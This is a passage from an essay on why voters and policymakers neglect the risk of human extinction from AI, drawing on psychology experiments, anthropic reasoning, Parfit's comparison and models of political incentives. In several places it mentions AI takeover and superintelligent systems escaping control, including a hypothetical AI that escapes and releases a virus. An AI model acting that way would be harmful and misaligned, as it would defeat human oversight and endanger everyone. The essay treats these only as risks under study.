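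But the affect heuristic also leads people to overrate the dangers of things they dislike. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, a majority of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If people's feelings about AI determine how they judge the danger of extinction, those respondents should overrate it. The heuristic might explain why AI enthusiasts are calm, but it can't explain why a public that mostly dislikes AI neglects the danger.

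### Distance and abstraction

Another proposed mechanism is psychological distance. According to the construal-level theory of the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about remote things more abstractly than about near ones. An event can be remote because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. An AI takeover could be remote in most of these ways. People would then think of it as "the end of humanity" rather than picture their own street or children, and the abstract idea might move them less.

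Yudkowsky noticed something similar without using the theory. He wrote that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss human extinction with perfect calm. He called this anecdotal and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risks.

The founding experiments on distance were small. In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues had 68 students in New York imagine a new apartment about 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away, and found a similar pattern.

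*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments and added new ones on social distance and likelihood, with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people described distant things more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

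| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | Effect in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home nearby or far away | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person like or unlike themselves | No suitable original | -0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | No suitable original | 0.03 |

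An effect size of 0.92 means that the average person imagining next year would choose more abstract descriptions than about 82% of those imagining tomorrow. At 0.08, the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% that would mean no difference. The effect for social distance was the opposite of the one predicted, perhaps because many of the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering and people chose them for someone like themselves. It disappeared when Calderon and colleagues corrected for this.

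A second project suggests that the choice of experiments was not the problem. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a psychology conference, repeated 20 randomly sampled published studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, and 19 failed to replicate. An earlier review had found a medium-sized effect across the published literature, but a reanalysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results put it near zero.

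The participants in the multi-laboratory study were mostly young, with a median age of 20, and they were thinking about doors and house moves. Perhaps distance matters more when the subject is death. People may also care less about what happens in thirty years than about what happens next week, regardless of how abstractly they think about it. But the idea that people neglect AI risk because they think about it abstractly now has very little experimental support.

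### Biases among people who build AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the findings he described were robust. Psychologists have since tried to repeat many well-known experiments and often failed. With this problem in mind, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases in 2018, later published as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. The list consists of effects that had reproduced well and that could lead developers to release a system nobody can stop.

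One bias Critch lists is the illusion of control, the tendency to expect more personal success than the odds justify. A review of 53 experiments found evidence of this tendency. Another is the mere-exposure effect. A review of 208 experiments found that people come to like what they encounter often, so engineers who have worked with a system for months may start to feel that it is safe. Critch also lists optimism bias, people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers, and the habit of sticking with a failing project because of the effort already spent on it. The last item is scope insensitivity, which means that people's reactions barely grow with the size of the harm.

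None of these biases depends on the danger being new. The mere-exposure effect could easily extend to the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every day. Optimism bias is harder to apply to the public, because someone can believe they are less likely than their neighbours to get cancer but can't expect to survive human extinction. Critch applies it to developers, who might think their own system safer than a competitor's. The list therefore helps to explain misjudgement inside AI companies, but does little to explain why voters worry less about AI than about prices.

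### What a clean record allows

Quite apart from psychology, people may infer too much from the fact that a disaster has never happened. Suppose that an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The highest value of *p* that the record still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. If the true yearly chance were higher, fewer than one record in twenty would be this clean.

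*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes of about 1 in 67,000 per year, or 0.15% per century. That is fairly reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. Those 77 years are still consistent with a yearly chance of nearly 4%, which would make a war within the next century almost certain. ChatGPT came out four years ago. The shortcut is too rough for so short a record, but the exact formula shows that humanity's survival over those four years rules out only a yearly risk of extinction from AI above 53%.

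These are upper limits, and each record is just as compatible with a chance of zero. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is clearly false for a technology that changes every few months. We would learn little about strong AI systems from a long record of surviving weak ones. So the lack of a precedent is a poor argument against the danger, though it isn't evidence for the danger either.

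In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget a rule familiar in aviation. The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely disregard it. Under this rule, showing that extinction is unlikely doesn't justify ignoring it unless the probability is low enough for an outcome that severe.

People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart. In a 1977 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. A gut feeling that an AI catastrophe is a million-to-one chance therefore deserves little trust. This is probably the best argument that people's judgement is faulty,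 because it doesn't assume that they always underestimate danger. It applies equally to people who are certain of doom, and Yudkowsky warns readers against using such findings only on their opponents.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that leave no observers. Nobody can find such an event in their own past, because it would have prevented them from existing. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories hidden for this reason. Similarly, someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, and can't conclude that the pond has no small ones.

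In the main example, each generation faces a 50% chance of a supervolcano eruption, and life survives only one eruption in ten. In any generation, the chance of an eruption that life survives is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance of no eruption is 0.5. Among the generations that life survives, the share with an eruption is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors looking back would typically find eruptions in an eleventh of past generations, when the true chance was one half, so the record would understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

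In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024), a philosopher then at Oxford, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, objecting that it ignores a second piece of evidence, the fact that life survived at all. Suppose the survivors find 10 eruptions in 110 generations. If the chance of an eruption in each generation were one half, life would last that long about 3 times in 10²⁹. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would do so about once in 12,000 tries. Survival is unlikely in both cases, but far less likely at the higher rate.

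According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out exactly. Once the survivors know that there were 10 eruptions, the chance that life survived all of them is 0.1¹⁰, however frequent eruptions are. Their survival therefore gives them no evidence about that frequency beyond the count itself. They should estimate the chance of an eruption at about 1 in 11, just as they would for a coin that had landed heads 10 times in 110 tosses.

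Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who has studied Earth's history from a safe distance. Jill would have existed even if a volcano had wiped out life on Earth, so her existence doesn't bias the evidence she sees, and she can take the record at face value. An Earthling, Jack, knows the same facts about the volcanoes. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate of the risk.

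The dispute is not quite settled. Thomas concedes that part of the argument depends on a contested question, how people should reason about chance events that affect how many observers exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had earlier reached a similar conclusion. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the shadow and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the time Earth will remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. Thomas seems to have the better argument, since people should reason from all the evidence they have, including their own survival. If so, the limit of 1 in 67,000 for natural extinction stands. The result matters little for AI, because there is no long record of advanced AI for a shadow to distort.

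### When people overrate rare dangers

Availability can lead people to overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. The participants who underestimated disease also overestimated murder. Wiener acknowledged this in 2005, noting research in which people neglected routine risks and overstated rare, dreaded ones. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* reports experiments with electric shocks and arsenic suggesting that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people's concern hardly varies with its probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect the public to demand a large government response after a terrorist attack even if the remaining danger is small.

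*Worried about shark attacks or terrorism?* (Newell, Donkin and Navarro, 2017) cites a poll in which 38.5% of respondents were afraid of becoming victims of terrorism, which had killed 71 people in the United States in ten years. But it also cites the researcher David Landy, who doubts that fear explains why people overestimate rare things. When Landy asked Americans what share of the population is Muslim, they guessed around 10%, while the true figure was just under 1%. If people tend to overshoot whenever they estimate a small quantity, they would also overestimate an unlikely danger, including one they had never seen.

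A detailed story can have a similar effect. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than either one alone. Each added detail might likewise make a vivid account of an AI system that escapes, builds a virus and releases it seem more credible.

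Yudkowsky points out that people make the opposite mistake with lists of alternatives. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 52% chance that at least one will occur, but people usually guess lower. Extinction could happen in many ways, so someone who considers them one at a time and finds each unlikely may underestimate the total risk. People may therefore overestimate the risk from AI when they have a single gripping story in mind and underestimate it when they have a long list of possibilities.

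Specialists can lean towards alarm for a different reason. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* observes that most worrying possibilities look less worrying after close study. Concern persists about risks that nobody can study properly. AI is much harder to analyse than climate change, which could explain some of the concern about it. That concern can still be rational, since a danger that nobody has ruled out may be real.

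### Worried people with other priorities

Many Americans expressed concern about an unprecedented disaster from AI in 2023, and most did in September 2026, which fits poorly with the original view that people can't take such dangers seriously. Wiener's prediction that experts would worry more than the public doesn't clearly hold for AI either. Prominent researchers disagree sharply, and a voter who calls extinction likely is more pessimistic than many of them.

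A defender of this view could reply that people would worry even more if they judged the danger correctly. That can't be tested without the true probability, which nobody knows. Yudkowsky himself warns that every uncomfortable truth will resemble some known error, and tells readers to settle the facts before accusing anyone of bias.

Availability works better as an explanation of low salience. A poll question about extinction brings the idea to mind, but little in daily life does, whereas shopping regularly reminds people of prices. People could therefore sincerely report concern about AI and still not think of it when asked what matters most to them. This is an extension by analogy, because the experiments measured estimates of frequency, not political priorities. The explanation also has to account for films, which have given many people a ready image of a machine takeover.

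Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because people are often slow to respond even to dangers they can see. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, notes that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a waiting room, and 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happens with existential risks, as each person sees everyone else apparently calm and concludes that there is no emergency.

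If people worry little about AI because they can't easily recall examples of the danger, a serious and visible accident should quickly make them worry more. They might then prepare mainly for another accident of the same kind. After September 11, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft, which Yudkowsky considers far too narrow a lesson. If AI displaces humanity slowly, there might never be an accident to learn from.

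Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that scholars have only a limited basis for assuming that voters would give neglected risks, including AI, higher priority if they understood how much damage those risks could do. Much writing on such risks makes this assumption. The voters who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher are hard to reconcile with it. If they meant what they told the pollster, they already accepted that the danger was real, and correcting their estimate of its likelihood would not have changed their priorities.

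## The view that people do not see extinction as a special loss

On this explanation, voters who think AI will probably kill everyone may still put other issues first because they judge how bad a disaster is by how many people it hurts, and think the end of the species adds little to the harm.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit posed the question in a form that psychologists could later test. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the total war the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars. He thought the second difference was greater, and expected most people to disagree. Schubert explained in the talk *Psychology of existential risk* (2018) that Parfit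 cared most about the future that humanity would lose.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber, three psychologists then at Oxford, tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and didn't name a cause. They also lowered the first death toll from 99% to 80%, to make humanity's recovery more believable to participants.

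The last change matters for the arithmetic. With about 8 billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead costs 6.4 billion lives, and the step from 80% to 100% costs another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths will find the first gap four times as large. Now let *N* be the number of people alive and *F* the badness of losing humanity's future, measured in deaths. The second gap is larger if

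0.2*N* + *F* > 0.8*N*,

which means that *F* has to exceed 0.6*N*, or 4.8 billion deaths. In Parfit's original version it would have to exceed 0.98*N*, or 7.8 billion, so the new wording makes it easier to agree with him.

A loss equal to 4.8 billion deaths is small compared with the number of people who might yet live. Even if the population never recovered, the 1.6 billion survivors, having children at today's rate, would produce about 26 million births a year, or 4.8 billion in less than two centuries. Someone who counts a lost future life as equal to a death and expects humanity to last even a few more centuries should therefore side with Parfit. People who choose the first gap must be giving future lives much less weight, doubting that those lives would happen, or not thinking about them.

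### What people answered

Most people think extinction is bad. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called it bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 on average. They also leaned towards funding prevention ahead of education, health care and social security, with an average of 5.4 where 4 was the midpoint. This is surprising because the public hardly mentions extinction when choosing its top issues. But participants had just answered several questions about the end of humanity, and they did not have to give anything up to agree.

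The main experiment involved 1,251 British participants in five groups. The control group read only the three outcomes. A second group read about zebras dying instead of humans, and a third about a catastrophe that made 80% or 100% of people sterile. A fourth read the control version, but was also reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future if everyone died. The last group was told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

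Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap was larger. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who found the second gap larger, and so considered extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
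|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Parfit's prediction held in all three control groups. The control figures may even be slightly too high, because they leave out people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, as 44 of the 257 participants in the British control group did. Some of them may have thought that a ruined world was no better than an empty one, and if so, they probably did not see extinction as a special loss. Counting all 257 participants lowers the share who did from 23% to 19%.

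Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims. When the victims were zebras, participants presumably felt less for each animal and thought more about the species. People also seem to forget about the future unless something reminds them of it. The reminder contained nothing an adult wouldn't already know, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert (2019) concluded that the public's views on the matter "may be relatively unstable".

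The reminder told participants in bold type what to think about, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans judged the first gap larger.

The utopian version is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once. It described a wonderful future, and it added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the control version had not mentioned. Some of the increase may have come from this second change. But the preliminary survey also suggests that the quality of the future matters to people. Participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and the better they thought it would be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51).

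Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the control version, 24 of the 28 (86%) who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This fits the idea that people work on the problem because they see extinction as a special loss. But the researchers recruited them through a newsletter and online groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Parfit's argument is well known in the movement, so many of them may have adopted the view after they joined.

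### An ending in which nobody dies

The sterilisation version is the only one in which humanity ends without anyone being killed. Everyone alive lives out their life, but no more children are born. In Britain, 47% of participants found this extinction uniquely bad, twice the share in the control group. In the United States, 29% did, compared with 19% in the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

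Schubert and colleagues did not ask about AI, but the sterilisation version is the closest of the five to peaceful replacement, in which people might stop having children and leave the planet to machines. This comparison is an inference, and the two cases differ. In the sterilisation version, a catastrophe takes away people's ability to have children, which would be terrible for many of them, whereas in peaceful replacement they would choose not to have any. The sterilisation version also leaves nothing in humanity's place. Some participants who minded an empty planet might not mind one full of flourishing AI systems, while others might think it worse to lose the planet to machines than to leave it empty.

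The results also don't show how much a peaceful ending would alarm people, because participants compared two gaps and never rated how bad the whole event was. Someone could easily think the end of the species is the worst thing about universal sterility and still find sterility far less frightening than a massacre. If people react to replacement in the same way, they would notice the loss of humanity's future more if nobody were killed, but worry less overall.

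### Attitudes to replacement by AI

No published study seems to have asked people directly whether replacement by AI would be better or worse than extinction. ORI's *The End of the World*, the description of a research project that began in May 2025, calls the literature on extinction "scanty" and promises the first systematic study of what the public believes about human extinction and about catastrophes that might cause it.

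Even surveys of specialists group extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected people to live on comfortably under AI rule could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

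The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI, slightly more than the 63% who supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. One might expect people who liked the idea of worthy successors to be less worried about machines that can feel. But some may have supported the ban to spare the machines from suffering.

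Other Americans seem willing to hand over power. Beliefnet, a website about religion, reported a poll in which 41% of young voters, and 55% of the conservatives among them, supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. More than a third would let AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. These people were agreeing to give up control, which could lead to replacement, but the question did not mention that possibility. They also had nothing at stake when they answered, and their answers may partly express disgust with politicians.

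People may also mean different things by "the end of the world". UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a study finding that belief in the end of the world is common in the United States and affects how people respond to global threats. The study's lead author, the psychologist Matthew Billet, told DW that some people mean human extinction, while others mean a transformation of civilisation that may lead to utopia. Someone who has such a transformation in mind could expect AI to end the world as we know it and look forward to it.

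A proper test could add a fourth outcome to the experiment, in which AI systems peacefully replace humanity and have a long and happy future. Comparing it with the other outcomes would show whether people who regret the lost future want a future specifically for humans or would accept any good future.

### How likely extinction would have to be

People can see extinction as uniquely bad without making its prevention their top priority. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked about priorities in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered it important to prevent extinction and wanted society to spend far more on it, but saw it as only one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% for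 prevention to become the highest priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a preprint of the same research, specifies that both figures are for the United States, so they don't show how high the chance would have to be for Chinese participants.

A threshold of 30% would explain the low priority of extinction if most people thought the risk was far lower. It fits less well with the quarter of voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely but ranked other issues higher, since "likely" should mean more than 30%. Those voters may have used the word loesely, or had a higher threshold than the median. People may also not know in advance what would change their priorities, and a participant who says 30% might in fact require 60%.

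Coleman and colleagues also tried to change participants' minds with reasoned arguments, but these had little effect on how important people thought extinction was compared with other issues. They call these judgements "relatively fixed", whereas Schubert had called the public's views relatively unstable. Both could be right, because the two teams measured different things. People can change their minds about which of two imaginary gaps is larger without giving anything up, but to move extinction up a list of priorities they have to move something else down, and they may have good reasons for caring about the other issues.

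### Dividing money among several dangers

People who do care about preventing extinction have to decide which dangers to work on, and experiments suggest that they choose badly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, start from the fact that humanity has to survive every one of the dangers it faces. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all *n* of them is a product:

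*S* = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × … × (*s*ₙ + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a danger if nobody spends anything on it, *v* is the share of the budget spent on it, and *a* is how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance.

Elga and colleagues give an example with two dangers. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second, and the whole budget could raise either the first figure to 9% or the second to 80%. The first option is better because what counts is the chance of surviving both, even though the second option adds 40 percentage points instead of 5. If the dangers are independent, the first option raises the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the second raises it to 3.2%.

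| How the budget is split | Survive first danger | Survive second danger | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| All on the second | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All on the first | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Half on each | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 60% on the first, 40% on the second | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

The best split gives more money to the danger with the lower ratio *s*/*a*. The ratios here are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1.0, which average 0.9. Each danger's share of the budget is 0.5 plus the average minus its ratio, so the first gets 60% and the second gets 40%.

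Splitting the budget evenly does almost as well in this example, but it can do much worse. Suppose spending the whole budget on one danger would raise humanity's chance of surviving it from 10% to 60%, and spending it all on another would raise the chance of surviving that one from 80% to 90%. Spending everything on the first would give a 48% chance of surviving both, while an even split would give only 30%.

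In experiments by Elga and colleagues, 2,072 Americans each played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three unnamed dangers. On average they spread the money too evenly. They gave more to the dangers that money would reduce most, as they should have, but not enough to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the options in terms of survival instead of disaster did not help. Nor did also telling another group how many times higher each chance of survival would be if that danger received the whole budget.

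The participants already had the goal of preventing every catastrophe, so these mistakes had nothing to do with how much they valued the future. The habit of spreading money evenly could still add to the neglect of AI, because someone who thought AI was by far the most dangerous and most preventable threat might give it the same share as asteroids and pandemics.

However, multiplying the chances of survival makes a large difference only when the dangers are large. If two dangers each have a 5% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, while subtracting the two risks from 100% gives 90%. People who share the median American's estimate would lose little by subtracting instead of multiplying. For them, money is nearly always best spent on the danger it reduces most, and participants handled that part of the problem better.

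### Neglect of the future or concern for the living

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they thought about the question longer. Their best evidence is the effect of the reminder. They also found that participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad, although people who think carefully can still have mistaken values.

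Other research suggests that most people do care about future lives when they consider them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found in nine experiments with 5,776 participants that people thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. A poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, reports that people would rather have a million humans alive at a time for 300,000 years than a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and the amount of happiness were the same, so participants seem to have valued humanity's survival for its own sake. People who hold these views but choose the first gap in Parfit's comparison as the larger one are probably overlooking something they care about.

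But many people may disagree with Parfit. Some philosophers hold that an event can only be bad if it is bad for someone. People who never exist don't miss their lives, and hardly anyone thinks a couple does wrong by having two children instead of three. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations harms nobody. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, raises the similar possibility that humanity's past and future have value only through what they mean to people alive now.

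Parfit replied that policies on energy or population affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people will exist. If harm requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, it is hard to explain why a policy that leaves those people a ruined planet is wrong, since they would never have been born without it. Most people do think it is wrong, which suggests that they don't limit their concern to particular victims. But one can accept this and still deny that there is any duty to make sure future people exist at all.

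So the experiments support both readings. Many people neglect the future because nobody has mentioned it, and change their answer when reminded of it. In the American sample, though, most people kept their view after the reminder, and it would be presumptuous to call that view an error when philosophers still disagree about it.

Concern for people alive today would be enough to justify a great deal of effort against a violent AI takeover. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths, or more than 5 million for each remaining year of the century. Malaria, by comparison, kills about 600,000 people a year. A voter who cares nothing for future generations but thinks AI is likely to cause extinction should therefore be very worried, if only for their own sake. That voter would need some other reason to give prices priority over AI, such as the belief that nothing the government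 does will make a difference.

If AI replaced humanity without killing anyone, and people lived out their lives in comfort, someone who cares only about harm to the living would have much less to object to, apart from the loss of influence and the risk that the comfort wouldn't last. Indifference to future generations is therefore a much better explanation for the neglect of peaceful replacement than for the neglect of violent replacement.

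## The view that incentives and stigma keep elites quiet

On this view, the neglect starts with the people who have power over laws, budgets, research and news. They may understand the danger, but raising it would hurt them personally while mostly benefiting others. A legislator may therefore accept that AI could kill everyone, think this would be terrible, and still never mention it. This view mainly explains gaps in the policy agenda and in news coverage. It could also explain why the public gives the issue little attention, if voters learn what matters from what politicians and editors talk about.

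### Paying for everyone's safety

If one country prevents human extinction, it protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. Suppose a safeguard against runaway AI costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, pays the whole cost and receives 4% of the benefit, or $40 billion. It loses $60 billion, although the world as a whole gains $900 billion. If the world's benefit is *B* and the cost is *C*, a country that cares only about its own citizens will pay for the safeguard alone only if

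0.04*B* > *C*,

so the benefit has to be more than 25 times the cost. If 25 such countries shared the bill equally, each would pay $4 billion and receive $40 billion. But each would do even better if the other 24 paid, since the safeguard would protect it anyway.

With extinction, however, the benefit can be so large that a country's 4% share justifies paying the full cost. Suppose the safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A country of 320 million people would then save an expected 3.2 million of its own citizens. American agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the country's own share of the benefit is worth over $32 trillion, and it should pay the $100 billion alone even if the safeguard cut the risk by only 1 in 32,000. Free-riding can explain why countries do less than would be best for the world, but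 not why a country that believed the warnings would do almost nothing.

The problem is worse for safeguards that only work if everyone adopts them. If one country stops its companies from building superintelligent AI and others carry on, that country gives up the profits while the risk hardly falls. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 civil servants and other policy specialists who worked on AI or biotechnology. The director of a non-governmental organisation said that regulation in one place might simply encourage businesses to move somewhere without it.

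In American debates, "somewhere else" usually means China. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, wants national rules that would help the United States win the race against China, according to a spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). An official may agree that the race is dangerous but think that losing it would be worse. If officials in both countries reason this way, neither country slows down. But the argument only makes sense if the winner can control the superintelligent AI it builds, because a country would gain nothing by being first to build one that escaped everyone's control.

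### Short terms and little time

Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years. A member who votes for a costly safeguard will soon have to answer to the companies and workers who lose from it. If the safeguard works, voters can't see what it prevented. If the danger is twenty years away, it will probably arrive in somebody else's term. This gives politicians a good reason to ignore distant risks, but a weaker one if they expect dangerous systems within a few years, when many of them would still be in office.

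Several people told Nathan and Hyams that such incentives shape their work. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies find it very hard to get steady funding for emergencies because governments treat each one as unpredictable. An official with experience of international bodies said staff there respond to instructions from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and agencies competing for the same budget. A specialist in health security said politicians have to put their own citizens first and will "be skewered" if they don't.

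But the interviewees also didn't attribute everything to incentives. One who had moved from government research to a campaign group compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing. Nathan and Hyams concluded that catastrophic risks get overlooked partly by accident. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* similarly argues that policymakers tend to give little attention to complex, emerging, technical or chronic issues, and that global catastrophic risk is all of these.

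Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, met more than 70 members of British legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent most of their time on constituents' problems.

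As of 2025, most of the British politicians whom García Martínez met had never heard a detailed argument that AI could cause human extinction. The view that elites understand the danger and keep quiet therefore doesn't seem to apply to them. Incentives may still explain why they had never looked into the danger, since a politician gains little from studying a subject that few voters raise.

### Why fear of extinction might make people impatient

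*The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, describes a less obvious incentive, which would affect voters as well as elites. People prefer to enjoy things sooner partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. Suppose each person has a chance *m* of dying in any given year, and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. The probability that a person is still alive after *t* years is

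(1 − *m*)ᵗ × (1 − *M*)ᵗ.

In the model, someone who cares only about their own life gives a benefit *t* years away exactly this much weight. They don't care whether they die of a heart attack or in a global catastrophe, so a percentage point of either risk makes them about equally impatient.

Now suppose the person cares as much about their descendants as about themselves. If *b* is the yearly birth rate, the family grows by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) each year for as long as humanity lasts. When births exactly replace deaths, this factor is 1, and the weight of a benefit *t* years away becomes

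(1 − *M*)ᵗ.

The risk of individual death drops out of the formula because the children will be there to enjoy whatever their parents miss. Extinction would kill parents and children alike, so having children does not offset that risk. Growiec and Prettner also work out a version in which people care about passing on their genes. Because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, having children only partly offsets the risk of individual death, and the risk of extinction still counts in full.

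The table applies this to a benefit 30 years away, assuming an individual's yearly risk of death is 2%. The weights are percentages of what the same benefit would be worth today.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Person who cares only about themselves | Person who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 100 |
| 1% | 40 | 74 |
| 5% | 12 | 21 |

People who come to believe in a high risk of extinction should therefore care less about the distant future. Impatient people invest less in projects whose benefits come late. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this includes projects to prevent extinction, so the motive to reduce the danger weakens as the danger grows.

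The model assumes that both risks stay the same from year to year, that people of all ages are equally likely to die, and that people have no other reason for impatience. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing anyone buys can change *M*. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe that a particular safeguard would work, since they would expect a lower risk and become more patient.

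This exception is larger than it sounds. If the population and its quality of life stay constant, the weights of all future years add up to 1/*M*. Someone who expects a 1% risk every year therefore values the whole future as much as 100 years of present life, and someone who expects 5% values it as much as 20 years. A safeguard that permanently halved the risk would add 100 years for the first person and only 20 for the second, as the paradox suggests. But a safeguard that cut the risk to 0.1% would add 900 years for the first and 980 for the second, while someone who already thought the risk was 0.1% would see no gain. So recognising the danger strengthens the case for measures that nearly remove it, even though it can weaken the case for measures that only partly reduce it.

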